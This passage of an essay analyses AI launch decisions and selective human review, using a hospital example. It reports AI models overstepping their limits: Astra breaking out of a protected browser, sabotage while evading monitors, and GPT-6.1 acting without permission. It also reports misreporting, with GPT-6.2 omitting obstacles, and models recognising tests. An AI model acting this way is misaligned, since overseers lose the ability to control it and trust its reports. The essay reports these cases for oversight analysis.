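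OpenAI also describes the choice as between deploying the update and withholding it. A short delay would have done little harm. A few days would probably have been enough for the testers to work out what felt off, or for a colleague to try the model on a few dozen prompts that invite flattery.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would formally consider a model's behaviour before each launch, and could block one over fabrication, deception, unreliability or personality. It committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an extra trial phase for volunteers in some cases, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Three months later Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had not arranged for anyone to verify its fixes independently. The company also had not disclosed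 who approved the update or what results a model needs before release.

### Meta's rules: when reviewers approve the harm

OpenAI's testers had only a vague sense that something was wrong. At Meta, the harmful behaviour was written down as an example, and the reviewers reportedly approved it.

In August 2025 Reuters described an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", in a story Global News ran as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The document set out what staff and contractors should accept from Meta's chatbots when building and training them. It allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to produce a false story about a named person's health if a disclaimer said it was untrue. According to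 the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the examples about children were erroneous and contradicted the company's actual policies, and that Meta had removed them. Meta did so only after Reuters asked about them. Hawley (2025), a US senator, emphasized this timing in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, in which he demanded the company's records. Meta had not changed other passages that Reuters asked about.

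A mistake in a company's chatbot standards is more serious than mistakenly approving one reply. In Tech Policy Press' *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*, Horwitz, a Reuters reporter, explains that Meta's staff and the contractors who moderate content and train its models consulted the standards to see what was acceptable, so one bad example could shape many conversations.

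Meta's document described the harm, so nobody there needed to imagine it, and the departments that approved the rules presumably had the power to change them. Either the reviewers didn't judge it to be a harm or nobody read the passage closely, and the published evidence doesn't show which. When several departments sign off on 200 pages, each may assume that another has checked the difficult parts, so a list of approvals is weak evidence of careful review unless it records who examined which rule. The hospital could avoid this by asking the pharmacist to approve the rules about medicines, instead of asking a committee to approve the whole policy.

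### GPT-6 Astra: restricting a dangerous capability

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy in place since December 2023, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human intervention. It also reaches that threshold if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target when given only a high-level goal.

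On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached this threshold. It had come to that conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

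In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work.

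By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had broken out of a protected browser and run commands on the host computer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) nevertheless argued that the new safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Further safeguards, including automated classifiers, were meant to handle requests that the model did not refuse.

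OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later, but at first offered its advanced cybersecurity functions only to a small group of testers. A wider programme for people who defend computer systems would follow. The company expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security work. Restricting a capability that has both good and bad uses hinders the good ones too, since people repairing a system need the same skill at finding flaws as attackers do.

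Restricting access helps against misuse, but much less against a model that does something unauthorised while carrying out an ordinary task. OpenAI addressed the second risk with training and with software that monitors the model's written reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was more likely than its predecessor to respect safety restrictions, but also harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could sometimes complete sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI released the model knowing that monitoring had become a weaker safeguard, because it judged that the model's better behaviour made up for this.

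### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2: shelving one model and releasing the next

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Reuters story in The Business Times, *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than before but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done.

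The model sometimes went ahead without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, which is based on the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, based on the same reporting, adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the *Wall Street Journal* did not name.

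These are problems of behaviour, like the sycophancy in GPT-4o, and in 2025 OpenAI had listed deception as one of the grounds for blocking a launch. None of these accounts shows that the earlier promise caused the later decision, but the decision is consistent with it. OpenAI was willing to hold back a flagship model even though the model had improved in other respects.

On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company again tightened its limits on cybersecurity help. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026), it accepted that the new model would be less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security tasks.

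GPT-6.2 Astra also has a flaw that resembles one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. According to OpenAI's safety document, quoted at length by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other tests of whether it behaves as intended. OpenAI said it was investigating the omissions.

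The flaw may well be milder in GPT-6.2 than in GPT-6.1. But OpenAI has not publicly stated how much misreporting is too much, so an outsider cannot tell whether the new model met the company's existing standard or the company relaxed that standard.

### Thresholds written in advance, or judgment at the time

Like the hospital, a developer needs to set its thresholds early because they look negotiable once a product is nearly ready. By then customers are waiting and a competitor may be about to launch. If a threshold is already in place, a manager who wants to carry on must argue openly for breaking it. Outsiders can also check whether a company kept to a published threshold, which they can't do for GPT-6.1 because its threshold is unpublished.

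The main argument for discretion is that a threshold covers only the harms its authors thought of. GPT-4o passed its tests because none of them measured sycophancy, and the only warning came from people who had no measurements to support it. Thresholds based on test results also become less reliable if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and thezvi expects evaluations to become more misleading over time.

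Even a detailed threshold leaves much to judgment. OpenAI's experts had to decide what counts as "many" systems and how well protected a system must be. The company sensibly dealt with some of this uncertainty by acting as soon as it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold, instead of waiting for proof. But the threshold only determined when OpenAI had to slow down. Releasing Astra depended on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI made that judgment about its own product.

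Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's article *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors were racing ahead.

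Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told *Time* he worried that after losing a clear tripwire, danger might increase gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Another objection is that a pledge to pause is supposed to withstand competition, so one that lapses when a competitor is close offers little protection when it is most needed.

Anthropic's argument is stronger for long pauses, which could give a competitor time to build the same system, than for short ones. OpenAI's two-week pause that August was costly, but the company still released its flagship model in September.

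A deployer like the hospital is seldom in such a race, so it has less reason to abandon a threshold and can combine the two approaches. It could keep the firm stopping conditions in its risk register for known harms. It could also let any tester who thinks something is wrong delay the launch for a week, without proof, while a colleague investigates. The one-week limit keeps a vague worry from blocking the project indefinitely. The hospital should record how often such worries turn out to be justified.

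### Why a withheld release proves little

Nobody can observe what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done to its users. It might have caused serious harm or only minor frustration for a few programmers. Shelving it was reasonable given the test results, but the decision does not show that human foresight prevented a disaster.

GPT-4o shows the same problem in a case where OpenAI overruled the warning. The testers' doubts look wise now because the model was released and the public saw the result. If the company had listened, it would have had good automated scores, satisfied trial users and a few colleagues who thought the model felt off, and its decision might well have looked needlessly cautious. Similarly, the lack of strong evidence of GPT-2 misuse by November 2019 could mean that the staged release worked or that the model was never very dangerous.

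A bank learns whether the applicants it accepted repay their loans, but not whether those it rejected would have. Similarly, a company that looks only at its released models will see the harms it failed to prevent but not those it prevented. The cost of withholding a model is easier to see, in lost sales and idle staff. Managers who learn from this record will tend to become less cautious, even if their caution was justified. A company can also take credit for withholding a model it considered dangerous, because nobody can show that the model was harmless.

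Developers can use simulations to help predict how a model will behave after release. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. OpenAI reported that Astra's predecessor, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. These results are some evidence of what each model would do in the same situation, although a model that recognises the simulation may behave better in it than elsewhere.

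If the hospital decides not to launch, it can still learn more than most developers about what would have happened. For a month, the model could draft a reply to every message while nurses write the real replies and patients never see the drafts. At 500 messages a day and one wrong interval in 1,000 drafts, the pharmacist should find about 15 errors. The hospital could then estimate how often the model would have put a patient at risk, but not how many of the 15 errors a nurse would have missed or how many patients would have followed the advice.

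## Choosing which outputs a person must check

If the hospital launches the model, its nurses will not have time to read every draft closely. Suppose that a year later it receives 1,000 messages a day instead of 500, and that a newer model makes harmful errors half as often. (These figures are invented, like the others in this example.) Ten drafts a day are still harmful. A short formula gives the number that reach patients:

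harmful outputs that pass = volume × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) uses the same formula and adds that an institution sees only the errors its reviewers catch. If tired nurses catch fewer errors, the hospital will record fewer errors, and the model will seem to have improved.

### Reading everything or reading what a filter flags

In the first design, nurses read all 1,000 drafts for one minute each and catch 40% of the harmful ones. This takes 16.7 hours of nursing time a day, and the nurses miss 6 harmful drafts.

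In the second design, a software filter flags 200 drafts, including 8 of the 10 harmful ones. Nurses read only the flagged drafts, which takes 13.3 hours at four minutes each. They catch 75% of the harmful drafts they read, so they stop 6 and miss 2. The 2 that the filter missed go out unread, so 4 harmful drafts pass in total. The formula also gives 4 if it uses a catch rate of 60%, which covers all 10 harmful drafts, as in Manheim and Homewood's measure.

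The second design passes fewer harmful drafts only if the nurses catch more than half of the 8 that the filter flags, because the first design already catches 4. If they skim the flagged drafts and still catch only 40%, nearly 7 harmful drafts pass. If a weaker filter found only 5 of the 10, the nurses would have to catch more than 80% of those 5 to do better than the first design.

The catch rate is plausibly higher on flagged drafts because the nurses spend more time on each and because one in 25 is harmful instead of one in 100. People disproportionately miss rare targets, according to research that Naito cites. But both catch rates here are invented, and a real hospital would have to measure its own.

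| Design (invented figures) | Nursing time a day | Harmful drafts that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Read all 1,000, one minute each | 16.7 hours | 6 |
| Read all 1,000, four minutes each | 66.7 hours | 2.5 |
| Read a random 200, four minutes each | 13.3 hours | 8.5 |
| Read the 200 flagged, four minutes each | 13.3 hours | 4 |
| Read the 200 flagged and a random 50 of the rest, four minutes each | 16.7 hours | 3.9 |

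The table assumes that nurses catch 75% of errors whenever they spend four minutes on a draft. This probably makes the designs in which harmful drafts are rarer look better than they are.

Random sampling helps the hospital learn what the filter misses, which it cannot learn by reading only flagged drafts. It is a poor safeguard, though, since most harmful drafts never enter the sample. In the last design, nurses use the 3.3 hours that the filter saves to read 50 unflagged drafts a day. They would find a harmful one about every 11 days. That protects very few patients, but after three months the hospital would have about eight examples of harmful drafts that the filter missed.

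### Severity, reversibility and whether anyone would notice

The hospital still has to decide what the filter should flag. Severity is the obvious criterion, and the risk register already contains the ratings. A nurse should check a possible wrong dose before a possible rude remark.

How easily a mistake can be undone helps determine when a person should check the output. For agents that operate a computer, *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests that logging and a later check may be enough for low-risk navigation, while high-impact actions generally need a preview or explicit approval. The hospital could check appointment replies in the afternoon and phone anyone who got the wrong time, but a nurse has to check a dosing instruction before it is sent.

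It is easier to overlook whether a reviewer could recognise the error and act on it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, score each answer by multiplying the chance that it is wrong by how easily someone could correct it and how severe the error is, then dividing by the cost of review. They tested this on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, with capacity to review 20% of them. Ranking by risk alone selected about as many wrong answers for review as ranking by risk, correctability and severity together. But only about 43 of those selected by risk alone could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with about 102 under the combined ranking.

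Despite this improvement, the fuller ranking left every answer that overstated the scope of a claim unreviewed, because such errors are hard to correct. When errors were weighted by severity, it also left more error unreviewed than ranking by risk alone. Park and colleagues assigned the correctability scores themselves and did not test human reviewers. Their main measure also gives no credit for rejecting an answer without correcting it, but a nurse can delete a doubtful draft and write her own reply. Whether she would recognise the error therefore matters more to the hospital than whether she could repair the draft.

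This system gives a low score to a grave error that the reviewer wouldn't recognise. That is right in the sense that a nurse who reads the draft will probably approve it anyway, but the draft is still unsafe. If the model tells a patient that a headache can wait until Monday, the hospital should send the message to a doctor who can judge whether that's true, or not let the model answer such questions.

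Reviewers can also be selective within a single document. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) used the reviews of 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference to study which parts of an assessment most need a person. Human judgments on three of ten aspects, combined with AI judgments on all ten, predicted a submission's average score almost as well as human judgments on every aspect. Human effort was most valuable where the AI's scores did not track differences in human judgment that affected the outcome. An AI that is always slightly too generous is less of a problem, because a constant bias is easy to correct.

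This suggests that a nurse could check the dosing instructions in every draft and skim the rest. However, Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human judgments from existing reviews, which they say probably made the results look better than they would be in practice. The risks also differ, because one wrong sentence in a letter can injure the patient, while a small mistake in an unchecked part of a paper's assessment may hardly change its average score.

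### Using the model's confidence as a filter

The model could also flag its own doubtful work. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested four models on six kinds of document work from regulated financial services. Without confidence ratings, people had no basis for choosing which items to check, so they would have to review all of them. When the tool had to cite its sources and rate its confidence in each item, the share needing review fell to 49%, with a target of leaving errors in no more than 1% of items. Ahuja set the confidence threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, and the error limit held in 17 of 20 configurations.

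Halving the reading is a large saving, but with three failures in 20, an organisation should test the threshold on its own work first. The result also varied by task. When the models summarised long documents, perhaps the closest of the six tasks to drafting a letter, their confidence was barely better than chance at separating right from wrong. This fits Ibrahim and colleagues' warning that models express their own uncertainty poorly. Having the tool check its own work reduced the share needing review only slightly more, to 44%, and the error limit then held in 16 configurations.

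The hospital may do better with a filter based on facts it can look up. The filter could flag every draft that mentions a medicine and every message from a patient who takes methotrexate. The second rule matters because a harmful draft may not mention the drug at all.

### When it is safe to skip the check

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates the error rate below which checking takes more time than it saves. The threshold is the average time needed to find an error that is present, divided by how much longer an error takes to deal with if it gets through than if a reviewer fixes it. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and dealing with one that got through takes 600, so the threshold is 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below that, reviewers would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

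In the hospital's second design, 2 of the 800 unflagged drafts (0.25%) are harmful. If a nurse also needs five minutes on average to check each of these drafts, finding one harmful draft takes about 33 hours of work. Preventing an injury to a patient is worth far more than that. The hospital leaves these drafts unread because it has too few nurses, and it would be a mistake to record them as safe.

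Guessing the error rate is risky, especially if the guess is too low. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who thinks errors are a tenth as common as they are loses almost five times as much as one who thinks they are ten times more common, provided that errors are frequent enough for both to keep checking. The reviewer who underestimates errors also appears more productive, because the time saved is visible immediately and the harm from missed errors comes later.

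### Checking a plan instead of each step

An agent can take dozens of actions in a single task, and a person asked to approve each one can lose attention after many requests, nearly all of them harmless. This is called approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

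A person can instead check the plan before the agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes software developers who draft plans with their agents to make sure the agents understand the requirements and to make later oversight easier. One approval then covers many steps, and a misunderstanding is easiest to fix before work begins.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a command. If a hospital's agent proposes to renew this week's methotrexate prescriptions at their current doses, a nurse would be right to approve the plan, but she could not know that the agent will later enter one of them as daily instead of weekly.

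Showing people every step of an agent's work doesn't reliably help them catch its errors. In user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but consequential errors in a detailed log of an agent's actions. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

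A sensible compromise is for a person to approve the plan and then confirm only the steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the plan's scope. The hospital's agent could look up records freely but would have to stop before each prescription change and show the nurse the old and new instructions side by side.

### The dispute over scale

Some researchers doubt that human review can work once AI produces most of the material. Naito argues that review is meaningful only while the total time needed to check the items stays within the time reviewers have. Beyond that point, reviewers either leave some items unread or give each one less attention, so more errors pass. The institution may still approve as many items as before, which makes the decline hard to see from outside. Naito made the argument earlier in *The Supervision Paradox* (2026), which calls such oversight "nominal" and borrows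 Elish's term "moral crumple zones" for people who take the blame for a system they do not really control.

The problem is worse if output grows by a fixed percentage each year while staff numbers grow by a fixed amount, because the workload will eventually exceed what the staff can review, however many reviewers there are at the start. At 30% growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Selective review also postpones it. Reading 200 drafts instead of 1,000 cuts the workload by 80%, which gains about six years at that growth rate. More accurate models do not necessarily help, either. In Naito's example, an agency receives three times as many applications and halves its error rate, but still makes 50% more harmful approvals.

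Naito calls the capacity limit an uncalibrated hypothesis. A study of patent examiners that Naito cites gives it some support. Examiners with less time per application searched less and granted more patents, which were less valid on average. Naito's argument covers institutions that anyone can send material to, such as patent offices and courts, and explicitly excludes a fixed medical staff whose caseload the institution controls. The invented hospital falls somewhere in between because it controls how many patients it has but not how many messages they write, and patients can also use chatbots to write them.

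Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, raise an objection that would apply even if the volume never grew. They contrast narrow tools, which produce something like a risk score, with general-purpose models, which write the analysis itself. An officer can weigh a score against what else is known about the case, but to find an error in a written analysis, the officer must already know the right analysis or work it out independently. The model adds little if the officer can do that easily, and otherwise checking repeats the work the model was supposed to save. Relins and Birks conclude that a police force can get the full productivity gain only by relaxing the oversight.

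The usual reply is that people don't need to check every output. BCG, a consultancy, recommends more review for riskier outputs and warns that reviewing all of them can cancel out the efficiency gains. Ahuja's results suggest that this can work for some tasks. Checking also doesn't always mean redoing the work, because some errors take far less time to find than the text took to write. A nurse can compare a dosing instruction with the prescription in seconds, but she would have to read a long case file to know what a summary of it leaves out. Ahuja similarly distinguishes extracting fixed details from documents, which can be worthwhile even if people check every item, from judgment-heavy work, which may not be.

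Relins and Birks also doubt that organisations can tell which outputs are high-stakes. An incident summary may look routine until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child needs protection. This problem is serious for police forces because the same document may be used in many later decisions. It is less serious for the hospital's letters, since the hospital knows who will read each one and roughly what the patient may do with it.

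Naito also objects that an AI filter would itself need checking. That is true, but the hospital can measure how often the filter fails by checking a random sample of its decisions, and the sample does not have to grow with the number of messages.

Selective review only partly answers the two arguments. If messages double again to 2,000 a day, and the error rate, the filter and the nurses' catch rate stay the same, review takes 26.7 hours and 8 harmful drafts get through. The hospital also saves time by leaving most drafts unread, which means accepting a few errors that no nurse will see. The conflict that Relins and Birks describe therefore remains in a milder form.

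### When the answer is not to deploy

The second design is better than the first, but the hospital should not use either unchanged. Four harmful replies a day is about 1,460 a year. Suppose the newer model gets the dosing interval wrong in one draft out of 2,000, half the earlier rate, and these errors get past the checks as often as the others. One such error would then reach a patient about every five days, and under the risk register, a single case must stop the model from drafting replies about medicines. The hospital could exclude those replies from the model's work from the start, or have ordinary software copy the dosing instructions from the prescription. Relins and Birks likewise prefer narrow tools where they are available.

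If narrowing the use is not enough, there are several situations in which an organisation should not deploy:

- The likely error is grave and irreversible, and reviewers could not recognise it with the time and information they have. Hiring more of the same reviewers would not help.
- The best design the organisation can afford still lets through more harm than it decided in advance to accept.
- Checking costs as much as the model saves. If a nurse can write a reply in four minutes, a four-minute check of every draft saves nothing. BCG advises companies to include review time in the business case from the beginning, so that they can drop a project that no longer pays.
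- Nobody knows the error rate or what the filter misses, so the formula has no reliable inputs.

Relins and Birks think policing is in the last of these situations. They recommend pausing operational use of general-purpose models until there are evaluation methods and findings for specific police tasks, with an independent body deciding when the evidence is sufficient. The hospital could collect some similar evidence itself by generating drafts for a month without showing them to patients, but it would then be judging its own project.

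An organisation may need to reconsider the decision even when the model improves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that better AI can weaken the economic incentive to keep people vigilant. The responses it lists include limiting or delaying adoption, and relying entirely on the AI while accepting occasional failures. The hospital could reasonably accept such failures in replies about parking but not about methotrexate.

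## Reviewing drafts and answers before they are used

Sending a draft to a nurse protects the patient only if the nurse catches what is wrong with it. The hospital planned to have nurses read 200 flagged drafts a day and assumed they would catch 75% of the harmful ones. Experiments with doctors suggest that this assumption is optimistic, and that the order in which a reviewer reads things can also matter.

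### A procedure for the reviewer

A careful reviewer decides what the answer should contain before reading the draft, checks the claims that could do harm, looks for anything missing, and only then accepts, corrects or rejects the draft.

Suppose a nurse is reviewing an AI-drafted reply to a patient who asked about taking methotrexate tablets with food. Before opening the draft, she reads the question and the prescription. She notes that the patient can take the tablets with food, and that any mention of the dose should say once a week. She can then compare the draft with her notes. If she started with the draft, she would have to find faults in a text that already sounds like an answer.

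Next she picks out the statements that could injure someone, such as doses, intervals, advice to stop a medicine, or advice that a symptom can wait. She compares each one with a source that the model did not write, such as the prescription. She doesn't rely on the model's summary of the patient's record, because it may contain the same mistake as the draft. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) proposes similar checks for software that writes medication instructions. In this design, a person must review any instruction that contradicts the stored dose, timing or route of administration, or that lacks a known safety warning. The design has not yet been tested with users.

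Omissions need a separate check. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from medical consultations, observes that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* examined 356 draft notes and found accidental omissions in 18% of them and invented content in 11.5%. Serious omissions appeared in 2% of notes and serious inventions in 2.5%. The nurse's own list from the start helps here, because a draft that discusses only food may be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the patient's mention of mouth ulcers, which can be a sign of methotrexate poisoning.

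The nurse then decides what to do with the draft. If the letter is sound except for a wrong interval, she only needs to correct it. If it treats an emergency as routine, she should delete it and start again, because editing sentence by sentence can improve the wording without fixing the mistaken judgment. If she can't tell whether the draft is right, she escalates it by passing it to a doctor.

### Doctors reviewing messages and diagnoses

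The experiment closest to the hospital's situation is a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), which PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington each received 18 patient messages with AI-generated draft replies, and edited the drafts before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians missed two thirds of these on average, and only one physician addressed all four.

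According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft misspelled the name of a medicine and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug, and only five of the 20 physicians caught that error. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited.

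Two of the four errors were failures to recognise an emergency. A reviewer who only checked the draft's factual claims could easily have missed both, which is a good reason to read the patient's message first and judge how urgent it is.

If the hospital's nurses did no better than these physicians, they would catch fewer than 3 of the 8 harmful drafts that the filter flags each day. More than 7 harmful drafts would then reach patients, instead of the 4 that the hospital expected. The real number could be lower, because the physicians worked on invented patients. It could also be higher, because people tend to miss rare targets more often, and only one in 25 of the hospital's flagged drafts contains an error, compared with more than one in five in the experiment. Nobody in the experiment answered without a draft, so it doesn't show how many of the same problems the physicians would have missed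 unaided.

The physicians were mostly unaware of the problem. Ninety per cent said they trusted the drafts, and 75 per cent thought them safe to use. Medical students in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* had a similar difficulty. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, but their ratings didn't appear to distinguish helpful from harmful influence. A hospital therefore can't find out by asking its reviewers whether AI drafts are misleading them.

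A trial in Pakistan tested 44 physicians who had learned about these risks in a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

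For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since only half of the cases contained errors, the effect on those cases was presumably larger. But the comparison group received good advice rather than none, so part of the gap may be help that the first group didn't get. The trial can't separate that from the harm done by bad advice.

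Specialists can be misled too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each to a standard category, after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
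|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience offered more protection in a larger study of skin diagnoses by Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Its nearly 800 participants ranged from laypeople to primary care physicians. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that fluent explanations from a language model improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced their accuracy by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice, while medical students deferred to the AI more than experienced doctors did.

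It isn't clear why the experienced radiologists did so much worse than Xu's physicians. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have led them to trust the AI too much, and the tasks also differed. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from this kind of evidence that researchers should study deference to AI as dependent on conditions, not as an inevitable effect of using it. That seems right, so the hospital can't take its nurses' catch rate from any of these studies.

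### Questions the reviewer cannot answer alone

Many people ask generative models questions they could not answer themselves. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this situation. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs, and a reviewer who has seen the model's answer may already believe it.

The first experiment had 192 participants, who each answered four questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first answered alone and gave a confidence level, then questioned a language model for as long as they liked and answered again. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. The researchers had asked the model the same questions directly beforehand, and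 it had answered exactly three of each participant's four correctly.

Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% of the time afterwards, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had copied the model's original answers. On the one question in four where the model had been wrong, 72 of the 192 participants (37.5%) ended up with the right answer, fewer than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. In 20 of these 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer and argued for it during the conversation. Another 40 participants, about a fifth of the 192, reached the right answer through their own questioning, by drawing contradictions out of the model, piecing together what it told them, or both.

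In the second experiment, participants read long answers from a model and could check them online. Checking made them more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. So looking an answer up can mislead people. Someone who doesn't know a subject may search for the words in the answer, find pages that use the same words, and count that as confirmation. The nurse's check of a prescription is much safer because she knows which record would settle the question and what it would show if the draft were wrong.

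Both experiments used older models. A better model would be wrong less often, but its errors would not necessarily be easier to catch. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed earlier data that had seemed more encouraging, and concluded that reviewers had probably done well partly because they knew things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

People rely less on a tool after seeing it fail, but perhaps they don't adjust enough. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. If participants had expected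 the tool to keep failing at the rate they had seen, its value to them would have fallen from 45 cents after one failure to 25 after five. This comparison is rough because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and many may have doubted that they could.

Failures on easy diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than failures on hard ones. This experiment measured willingness to use the tool, not the ability to catch its errors. The two are related in practice, though, because a nurse who misses the model's errors has no reason to trust it less.

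### Code review

Programmers have an advantage over people who review letters, because they can run the code and see whether it works. But tests catch only the failures that somebody thought to test for, and a security flaw may cause no noticeable problem until an attacker finds it.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The assistant ran on a model several generations old, so the rate of flaws is weak evidence about current systems. The misplaced confidence may persist with newer models, since it resembles that of the physicians who thought the drafts were safe.

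OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) compared human reviewers with a model trained to criticise code, using ChatGPT-written code into which people had inserted bugs. The model found more of the bugs than the paid reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that weren't there. People who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms. They improved the result by rejecting bad criticism, which may be easier than finding the bugs unaided.

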